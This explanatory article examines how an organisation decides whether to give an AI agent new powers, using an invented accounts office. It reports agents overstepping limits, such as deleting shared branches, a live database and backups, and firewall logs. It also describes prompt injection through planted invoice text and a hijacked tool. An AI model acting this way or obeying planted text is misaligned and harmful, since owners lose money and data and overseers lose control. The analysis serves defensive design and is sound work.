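# Deciding Whether to Give an AI Agent a New Power: Permissions, Approval, Reversibility and Shutdown

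## What is decided when an AI agent is given a new power?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools, to reach a goal that a person gave it. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of model used in chatbots. Developers add tools, sources of data, some form of memory, and a loop that runs the model again after each action to choose the next one. Agents differ from chatbots in degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, places systems on a scale according to how well they achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapt to the unexpected and work with little supervision.

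A power is anything that widens what an agent can do, such as a tool, a credential (a password or digital key), network access, a budget, or permission to act without being asked. Some powers need no new software. For example, an organisation that stops checking its agent's work has given the agent a power, perhaps without anyone recording a decision.

The example here is an invented accounts office with one clerk. Its AI agent reads supplier invoices and drafts payments, and the clerk sends them. The office handles 500 invoices a month at an average of €1,500, so it pays out about €750,000 a month. The largest invoice is for €60,000. The office is considering letting the agent send the payments itself, which it could do at up to 20 a minute.

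### From a tool call to an effect

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to do something like move money. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each. It then produces a structured call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names one tool and fills in the details. A separate program, the host, executes the call. The result goes back to the model and can influence its next step. For Surapani and colleagues, any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve information is a tool call, so looking up a supplier's address counts, as does a bank transfer.

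In the accounts office, a call might specify the tool "draft payment" and a payee, an amount and an account number. The person who set the task, the model that picked the action, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be separate, and Surapani and colleagues attribute the security problem to that separation. When a bank receives a payment order under a valid credential, it can't tell from the credential whether anyone in the office wanted the payment.

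The office's decision may therefore leave the model unchanged, but the host will now execute a call named "send payment", under the credential and conditions the office chooses.

### Three meanings of "capability"

People use "capability" for three things about an AI agent that can change independently. One is skill, meaning whether the model can produce a correct payment order or spot a duplicate invoice. Tests measure skill, and it can change overnight when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent.

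The decision also covers permission, a rule or credential that lets the agent perform a kind of action on a resource. Reading the invoice mailbox is one permission and writing drafts in the ledger is another. In computer security, an older use of "capability" also refers to permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

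The remaining sense covers what the agent can actually bring about. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this "effective authority" and defines it as every operation the agent can cause the systems around it to perform at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories, to summarize the open issues in one repository. The task needs only two read-only tools. But if the user connected the assistant with an older, broad access token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository the user can open.

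In an accounts office, too, an agent can have power in one sense and lack it in another. A model with the skill to send a payment cannot do so without a credential. Yet an agent with no permission to send payments can still cause money to go to the wrong place if it puts a wrong account number into a draft and the clerk sends the draft unread.

### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Most advice on agent permissions starts from a principle in the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The principle is one of eight, and Levchenko (2017) reproduced the original pages in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security.

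Two other principles on the same pages also matter here. "Fail-safe defaults" means a system refuses access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused and may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" means the system checks every access, including those that resemble one it has already allowed.

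An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it is difficult to list in advance the permissions "necessary to complete the job". The author of a payroll program can list the files it will open because it does the same thing every month. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) traces the problem to the model, which "represents all possible programs at once", and observes that a typical agent has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task requires them. Parkinson and colleagues add that the permissions an agent needs can change during a task as new subgoals emerge. A fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for the current one. In their GitHub example, a token with read access to one repository is enough for the summary, but the user then asks for a fix to a failing build, which requires the assistant to write code.

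*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers fit permissions to the current task and adjust them as it evolves. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software could work out which permissions a task needs from its wording. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 office tasks from a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it required, and tested it on 100 more. The model withheld a needed permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that was given six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% and granted an unneeded one in 42%.

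Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions had to be ones the task required). Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings. The test was small, with a hundred synthetic tasks based on one company's written policy, and the results could differ elsewhere. However, the tasks were written out in full beforehand, and many agents' tasks are not.

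Organisations have struggled to apply least privilege to ordinary software too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows held more privileges than they needed. Much of that excess does no harm because nobody uses it. But an agent picks its own tools, so it may use privileges that would otherwise sit idle. In another study they cite, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

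### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

- Overeagerness. The agent has the right goal and goes further towards it than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of "old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
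- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action extend, for instance by handling a shared resource as if it were a test copy.
- Planted instructions, which engineers call prompt injection. Someone places text in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows that text instead of the user's request.
- A goal of its own. The model pursues an end that nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

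An AI agent that can make payments could wrongly send €60,000 out of the accounts office for any of four reasons. It might be overeager and pay a disputed invoice to avoid a late fee. It might mistakenly pay one invoice twice because the supplier sent two copies. It might follow a line of text inside a PDF that directs the payment to a new account. Or the model might send the money for some purpose of its own. The bank would process the payment the same way in each case.

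Many safeguards work against only some of the causes. A filter that scans invoices for planted text does nothing about duplicates, and clearer instructions to the agent won't stop an attacker who writes their own. Withholding a permission works whatever the cause, and Anthropic likewise concludes that its own defence is to block the action in all four cases. A decision about permissions has to hold for all four because nobody can know in advance which one will cause the next bad payment.

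How much the office should expect to lose also depends on the cause. Honest mistakes probably fall on invoices roughly at random, so the average of €1,500 is a reasonable guide to their cost. A person who plants an instruction chooses the amount, so the guide to that loss is the highest payment the office's systems allow. For the same reason, a trial month without incidents is decent evidence about mistakes but weak evidence about an attack that nobody has yet attempted.

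### What the accounts office has to ask

The agent will act on instructions such as "pay the outstanding invoices", whose words cover disputed invoices as well as agreed ones. The office therefore needs to know the worst way the agent could interpret an instruction that the words allow but their author did not intend. It also has to judge the power to send payments together with the agent's existing permissions, because the combination determines what the agent can do.

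A payment is much harder to reverse once it has been sent. The clerk can delete a wrong draft without losing money, but to recover a wrong transfer the office needs help from a bank or the goodwill of whoever received it. This makes approval before sending more important, and there is only one clerk to check 500 invoices. The office needs evidence on whether a clerk with that workload would catch a bad payment, and on whether a second AI model could handle the approvals instead. At 20 payments a minute, the agent could send the whole month's 500 in 25 minutes, so the office must also find out how quickly it can shut the agent down and whether doing so stops payments already in a queue.

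OpenAI's white paper was an early list of such questions. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices, with open questions about each: check that the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for some, give it cautious default behaviour, keep its activity legible to the user, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to an accountable person, and keep the ability to interrupt it. On approval, they say a large, irreversible financial transaction may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error.

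They also warn that small chances of error add up when a task takes many steps. Suppose an agent handles each invoice in ten steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would then finish about 90% of invoices without an error, leaving about 48 of the office's 500 with at least one.

The white paper also describes a hypothetical agent that can buy things. A user outside Japan asks it for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval, the user could have done the buying themselves, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. In the accounts office, too, the bank and the software vendor have some say in what a "send payment" permission can do. None of the white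 paper's seven practices covers protecting an agent from attackers who hijack it, which is one of Anthropic's four causes, and the paper acknowledges this gap.

### What refusal costs

The office could settle all of this by refusing the new power, but it would lose the benefits. Shavit and colleagues expect more agentic systems to save users time and let one person get through far more work, and they want any limit on an agent's actions weighed against the usefulness it removes. Here the main loss would be the clerk's time. If checking and sending a draft takes two minutes and the clerk's work costs €30 an hour, sending 500 payments a month takes nearly 17 hours and costs about €500. One lost payment of €60,000 would cancel ten years of that saving, and one of average size would cancel three months. On these assumptions, the new power pays for itself only if it adds fewer than four lost payments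 of average size a year and no large ones. Only additional losses count, because the clerk presumably sends money to the wrong account now and then too.

An advantage of refusing is that the office can still grant the power next month, whereas it cannot undo a transfer that has already gone through. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, supports this kind of caution and recommends limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

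But people work around refusals that get in their way. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention to them over time. Users can also switch off every permission prompt, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Parkinson and colleagues likewise expect that users who face repeated requests will approve broad increases in authority just to make progress. Noyan's figures suggest how often this pressure could arise, since whenever a task lacks a permission it needs, either the task fails or the user gets a request for more. A clerk with 80 drafts to send on the last afternoon of the month might give the agent their own banking password, and with it every permission the clerk has at the bank.

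## What is the worst plausible misreading of its instructions?

A misreading is an interpretation that an instruction's words allow but its author did not intend. It is plausible if nothing else the agent can see rules it out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly defines an underspecified request as one where the request and its context together do not settle which actions the user wants. The same words can therefore be clear in one office and ambiguous in another. "Pay the outstanding invoices" has one obvious meaning if the ledger has a column headed "approved for payment", but several if the ledger shows only which invoices are unpaid.

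One way to judge whether a misreading is plausible is to imagine a temporary worker on their first day, with the same instruction and the same files. They might pay a disputed invoice in good faith, but they would not move the office's money into a stranger's account for no reason. An agent that did so because an attacker had planted an instruction would be following the attacker, not misreading the clerk's instruction.

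### Why the worst reading should set the limits

Suppose the agent pays one duplicate invoice of average size, €1,500, every month, and a disputed invoice of €60,000 once every 40 months on average. If the office recovers neither payment, each misreading costs it an average of €1,500 a month. A six-month trial would reveal the duplicates, but there is an 86% chance that it would include no large disputed payments. If the office set its limits by the misreadings it had seen, it would probably guard against only half of its expected losses.

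The office can also estimate how much harm a misreading would do much better than how likely one is. It can look up the largest invoice in the ledger, but nobody can say whether the agent will misread an instruction once in 40 months or once in 400.

Safety engineers reason in a similar way. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows away from the town, because the engineers control the release but not the wind. Similarly, the accounts office controls which payments leave its account, but not whether the recipient gives the money back.

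Planning for the worst misreading would be wasteful for a minor power. If an agent may rename files in a folder that has a backup, the worst misreading would take a few minutes to fix, so the office can plan for the most likely one.

### A procedure for finding it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to consider what could happen if an agent misunderstood its task or exceeded its scope, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An organisation can do this in four steps:

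1. Write down the instruction exactly as the agent will receive it, and note what else the agent will see.
2. Vary the scope, the target, the timing, the quantity and the implied consent (what the agent could take the author to have agreed to).
3. Cross out the readings that the context rules out.
4. For each remaining reading, write down the worst effect the agent could cause with the proposed power before anyone noticed.

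For "pay the outstanding invoices" and the power to send payments, the result might look like this:

| What varies | A reading the words allow | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every unpaid invoice is outstanding, including disputed ones | The office pays €60,000 that it may not owe |
| Target | The right account is the one printed on the invoice, even if the ledger has a different one | €60,000 goes to a stranger |
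| Timing | Everything unpaid should go out now, including invoices due next month | About €750,000 leaves in 25 minutes, and the office can't pay wages |
| Quantity | A reminder or second copy is a separate invoice | The office pays €60,000 twice |
| Implied consent | The clerk accepts whatever it takes to clear the balances | The office pays late fees it had contested and goes into overdraft |

Readings can also combine. An agent that ignores due dates may well ignore disputes too.

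All five misreadings are already possible while the agent only drafts payments, but the clerk can delete a wrong draft. The new power changes the last column of the table but not the middle one. The office should therefore repeat the exercise for every new power, even if the instructions stay the same.

The table also helps the clerk write a better instruction, such as "Pay each invoice marked approved, once, on its due date, to the account in the ledger. If anything is missing, leave the invoice unpaid and tell me." This takes little effort and rules out most of the readings above, if the agent follows it.

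### Misreadings that have happened

Anthropic's incident log has examples of several of these variations. In the "old branches" case, the agent misread the scope of its instructions. The user had not said which copies they meant or how old a branch had to be, and the agent used its own search pattern to choose what to delete.

In another case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to a colleague. The instruction specified the action but not which job, so the agent guessed. An agent would make the same mistake if it paid the supplier whose name looked most like the one in the clerk's message.

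Consent can also be ambiguous. Under Anthropic's rules for the AI model that approves its coding agent's actions, "can we fix this?" is a question and does not authorise a fix. The example comes from those rules, not from the incident log, but a similar case is easy to imagine in an office. A clerk who asks "can we pay the printer this week?" may only want to know whether there is enough money in the account.

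A log like this shows that such misreadings occur, but not how often, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed. It also covers only one company's use of its own agent. Misreadings elsewhere can have far worse consequences. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a task meant for a test environment, deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

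### What hazard analysis adds

The procedure above is a small version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into sections and applies a set of guide words to each one: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts the method to systems that contain machine learning, describes how each guide word combines with an attribute to give a deviation, as when "more" and "pressure" give "more pressure". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough.

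Guide words can help people find readings that the five variations miss. "Reverse" might make someone think of credit notes, which record money a supplier owes the office and which an agent could pay as if they were bills. "Part of" suggests an agent that pays every supplier except one, who then stops delivering.

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design, but Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not. STPA analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, model who or what controls each part of the system, examine how each control action could lead to a loss, and then work out why that might happen. If a fraudster has tricked the clerk into approving a fake supplier, an agent that pays the supplier has read its instruction correctly. Analysts looking for deviations from the clerk's intention would find nothing wrong, but analysts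 who started with the loss "money goes to someone the office does not owe" could find the problem.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. A controller can fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop a safe one too soon or continue it too long. Stopping too soon is easy to overlook with payments. If the agent halts halfway through a batch, the clerk may not know which invoices it has paid, and a second run could pay some of them again.

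Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a hypothetical calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works as designed, so testing each one separately would miss the problem.

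To anticipate cases like this, Doshi and colleagues listed everyone the agent affects, wrote down what each person values and turned those values into possible losses. From the losses they derived requirements, for example that emails about a change must leave out private reasons for it. They wrote these requirements as rules for software outside the agent to enforce, and checked them in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify attendees. The check covered a limited number of steps in a simplified model and relied on private data being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

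*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The analysis also covered the people and checks around the model. One hazard was that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

### How often agents guess

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, to study the risks of vague instructions without doing real damage. Later experiments have varied the wording of instructions more systematically and used working tools or close imitations.

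Ji and colleagues wrote 69 maintenance tasks for software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They gave each task 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to others. They ran the 2,208 prompts on five combinations of a model and a harness (the software around the model that carries out its tool calls). The agents needed no approval to act. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

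The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they should have, in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination. Many runs ended without any action, and among the runs where the agent acted, the share was 56% to 68%.

Unclear targets lowered the agents' accuracy the most. When the agents acted on an instruction that fully identified the target, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 9%. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the rate from 51% to 29%.

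The agents were hardly more careful when the instruction implied that a mistake would be serious. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would spread and be irreversible. A clerk would probably check a €60,000 invoice more carefully than a €60 one, but on this evidence the office should not rely on an agent to do the same. This is another reason to base the agent's limits on the worst plausible reading of its instructions.

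These rates come from tasks that Ji and colleagues designed to be ambiguous, so they do not predict how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of the strongest available in mid-2026. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 48 tasks and wrote a complete version of each, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The results for some of the versions were:

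| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as before and the work would have looked complete, but they broke a constraint almost every time.

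The 4.7% is hardly a measure of carelessness, because Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that nobody had told them and deliberately supplied tools that would break those rules. But an office is in much the same position when the clerk knows which invoices are in dispute and has never written it down. The 98.7% in the first row is encouraging, since it suggests that agents mostly follow stated constraints. Even so, if the remaining 1.3% applied to each invoice separately, which the experiment does not establish, the office would have six or seven violations a month.

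### What clarifying questions gain and cost

An agent that is unsure could ask for clarification. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing tests and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details.

In one of the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 tasks when the instructions were complete. When information was missing, it solved 47% with no way to ask and 78% with the tool for asking questions. Agents had consistently failed half of these incomplete tasks in earlier trials, so the drop partly reflects how the tasks were selected. A task also counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded, which is a generous standard for an agent that sends payments, because the failed attempts might also have moved money. In a separate test on programming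 tasks, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that interacting with the user improved performance by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

Agents vary in how often they ask questions. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts at one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on a different set. The rate also varies with the harness. Ji and colleagues found that the same model asked in 32% of runs in its maker's own harness and 11% in another, possibly because the first has a specific tool for asking.

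Asking helps least with missing constraints. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. By this estimate, the share of runs that finished the task within its constraints would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The agents seldom asked about constraints. An agent notices when it can't find a file, but it has no reason to ask whether an invoice is disputed if the invoice looks ordinary and nobody has mentioned a dispute.

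Vague wording may be worse than missing information, but the evidence is mixed. Pu and colleagues observed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, while a complete omission could alert them that something was missing. Huang and colleagues, however, found lower success with missing information than with ambiguous information in all three categories. The word "outstanding" is vague in the same way as "the file".

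Each question also interrupts someone. If the agent asked about 97% of the office's invoices and each answer took two minutes, the clerk would spend about 16 hours a month answering, nearly as long as it now takes to check and send the payments. If it asked about 10% of the invoices, answering would take less than two hours a month.

The office can influence how many questions the agent asks through its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, but only 124 when they told it that the user was very busy, and those questions improved its results by less. Improving the questions is harder. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They addressed this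 by training the model in when and how to ask, which an office that buys its agent from a vendor can't do.

### What if the list is incomplete?

Nobody can list every way to misread an instruction, and engineers don't claim that their methods do. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that a HAZOP can give questionable results if it has too many or too few guide words, and that choosing suitable ones depends on the analysts' expertise. These limits would be a decisive objection if the office's safety depended on anticipating every misreading.

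But the office can limit the damage from a misreading without predicting the misreading itself. It might allow the agent to pay only accounts already in the ledger, pay each invoice number only once, and send no more than €5,000 per payment and €40,000 per day. The office pays out about €34,000 on an average working day, so most ordinary business would fit. Software outside the model would have to enforce these limits, since an agent that misreads one instruction can misread another. With the limits enforced this way, no misreading could cost more than €40,000 in a day. Without them, an agent making 20 payments a minute of €60,000 each would send €1.2 million a minute and could empty the account almost at once. A loss of €40,000 would still cancel nearly seven years of the savings in the clerk's time, so the office might prefer a lower limit and leave more invoices to the clerk.

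Results from Ji and colleagues support this approach. Agents exceeded the proper scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of task, when the task involved a single, separate object, such as one file or one issue in a list. They did so in 60% to 77% of runs when the task involved a shared mechanism that affects many things, such as the routing of web traffic. Ji and colleagues conclude that the danger of a vague instruction depends partly on what the system lets the agent touch.

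The list of misreadings is still useful when there are limits on effects. A disputed invoice for €1,500 from a regular supplier would pass all four limits, because the payment looks like any other. The office can stop it only if somebody has thought of disputes and marked them in the ledger. A list of losses can have gaps too, but it is shorter and easier to check because many misreadings lead to the same few losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

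The daily limit also covers only payments the agent itself sends, so it doesn't cover a €60,000 payment that the clerk sends to an account number the agent has changed in the ledger.

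## What can the agent reach with the permissions it holds?

An agent's reach is everything it could bring about by combining its permissions, including through people, programs and other agents. A list of permissions understates this reach because it shows each permission separately and leaves out what the agent could do with several together.

Suppose the accounts office lets its agent edit supplier records so that it can correct an address or a bank account number. Later the office also lets it send payments, but only to accounts already in those records. Neither permission alone lets the agent pay anyone except an existing supplier. With both, it can enter any account number in a supplier's record and then pay that account, so the rule about existing accounts offers no protection.

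The agent's own payments would still be limited to €5,000 each and €40,000 per day. It could send a stranger eight payments of €5,000 in 24 seconds, then nothing more until the next day.

The office could catch this by reviewing the permissions in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten permissions form 45 pairs. The coding assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example has about 40 tools, which form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Following the links from one permission to the next takes less work than reviewing every combination.

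### Drawing the graph

A reach graph has a point for each permission, credential, file and system, and an arrow from each point to whatever it unlocks. An office can draw one on paper:

1. List every credential the agent holds or could find. This includes passwords, keys and tokens in any file, message or old script that it can read.
2. Write down what each credential and permission unlocks. Go by what the service will accept, not by the purpose for which somebody created the credential.
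3. Draw the arrows. If an effect requires two permissions, join their arrows.
4. Add everything the agent can now reach to the list, and repeat the steps until a full round adds nothing new.

Suppose the office's agent can also read a shared folder, because some suppliers' contracts are there. The clerk keeps a note in the same folder with the password for the bank's website. The rounds would go like this:

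| Round | What the agent can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the mailbox and the shared folder, edit supplier records, send payments to accounts in the ledger | The office granted these permissions |
| 1 | Pay any account, up to €40,000 a day | It can edit the records that the payment software checks |
| 1 | Divert a payment that the clerk sends | The clerk relies on the same records |
| 1 | Log in to the bank as the clerk | The password is in the shared folder |
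| 2 | Pay any account, up to the bank's own limit | The office's limits apply only in its payment software |
| 3 | Nothing new | |

Here, permission to read a folder leads to the largest loss, in a way that bypasses every limit the office has set. Someone reading a list of the four permissions would probably think it the least dangerous.

The graph shows what an agent could do, but not how likely it is to do it. It is worth drawing for an agent, even though nobody draws one for a clerk who can reach just as much, because the clerk knows whose password is in the note and what it is for. An agent that runs into an obstacle may treat the password as another tool, and it regularly reads text from people outside the office.

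### The confused deputy

Those outsiders belong in the graph too. A supplier has no permission to use the office's ledger or its bank account, but can send an email that the agent reads, and the agent has both permissions. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority can get the program to use that authority for them.

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's short 1988 article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code written by people into code a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one user gave its name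 for the output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, the way the accounts office's agent handles emails may be safe while it only drafts payments but dangerous once it can send them, even if nobody changes the model.

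The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command for choosing between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities in the older sense of the word, which are unforgeable tickets. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the ticket both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user who has no ticket for the billing records can't make the compiler overwrite them.

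The joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies applies the idea to AI agents. In its invented scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to depend on the procurement agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and sends it carefully worded requests through that tool. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

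An organisation that reviewed this tool separately would have rated it low-risk, since the tool could not pay anyone. A reach graph would show an arrow from the tool to the agent and another from the agent to the money. The same guidance describes a case without a break-in, in which an employee outside the IT team asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee's do not.

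Hardy's solution is harder to apply inside a language model, which receives the clerk's instruction and the supplier's text together and may act on either. But the office can apply it outside the model, in the payment tool. The tool could accept only a reference to an approved invoice and take the payee, account and amount from the ledger, so text in an email could no longer supply an account number. This protection is lost if the agent can edit the ledger.

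### Can software prove that a permission won't leak?

Ideally, a program would read all the office's permission settings and prove that the agent could never pay a stranger. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no program can answer such questions for every possible system.

They represented a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A finite set of commands can change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations. The six possible operations are adding a right, deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner.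 Because a rule lets owners share their files, he can then give Joe the right to read it.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a subject a right that it should not get. Harrison and colleagues proved that this is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly for every system in a finite time. Commands can keep creating subjects and objects, so the table of rights can grow without limit and serve as a computer's memory, while the commands imitate the steps of any program. A right then leaks exactly when that program reaches a certain state. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no general procedure can predict, for all programs, whether that will happen.

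Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the result doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe or finding a method that works for a whole class of systems. They gave such a method for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they considered this class unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard it is to check safety for that class.

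Other restrictions make the question easy. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in which the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the number of users, files and permissions, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. The system, which became known as the take-grant model, represents permissions as a graph in which rights can spread in only a few ways. A subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can pass its own rights to the other.

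The accounts office should be most careful with permissions that change other permissions, even though they may look like routine administration on a list. If the users, files and rules are fixed, someone can draw the graph in an afternoon and it will stay correct. An agent that can create accounts, issue credentials, start other agents or change access settings can make the graph out of date while it works.

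The paper method described above avoids undecidability by using a finite list and assuming that the agent keeps every right it gains and uses every link. It can therefore raise false alarms, for instance if one permission always expires before the agent receives another. It can miss a danger only if the list or the arrows are incomplete. A false alarm takes the clerk a few minutes, so these simplifications are reasonable for a small office. In a large company where most things connect to everything else, a graph of every possible link might be too crowded to help.

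### A theory of least autonomy

One way to thin out the graph is to keep only the links that join distant parts of an organisation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) develops an approach along these lines for organisations with several agents. It proposes adding a principle of least autonomy to least privilege. Least privilege limits what each agent may access directly, while least autonomy also limits what an agent could bring about through other agents it can influence.

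The theory starts with a measure of distance called the blast radius. Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, then divisions, departments, teams and individual resources. The blast radius between two actions is

d = F / 2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If two resources have only the whole organisation in common, D is 0 and the fraction is 1/2. If they share a division, it is 1/8, and each further level divides it by four. Since F can at most double the result, two very sensitive resources in one division still count as closer than two ordinary resources in different divisions. Parisel proves from this that the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource, so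 the resources fall into neatly nested groups.

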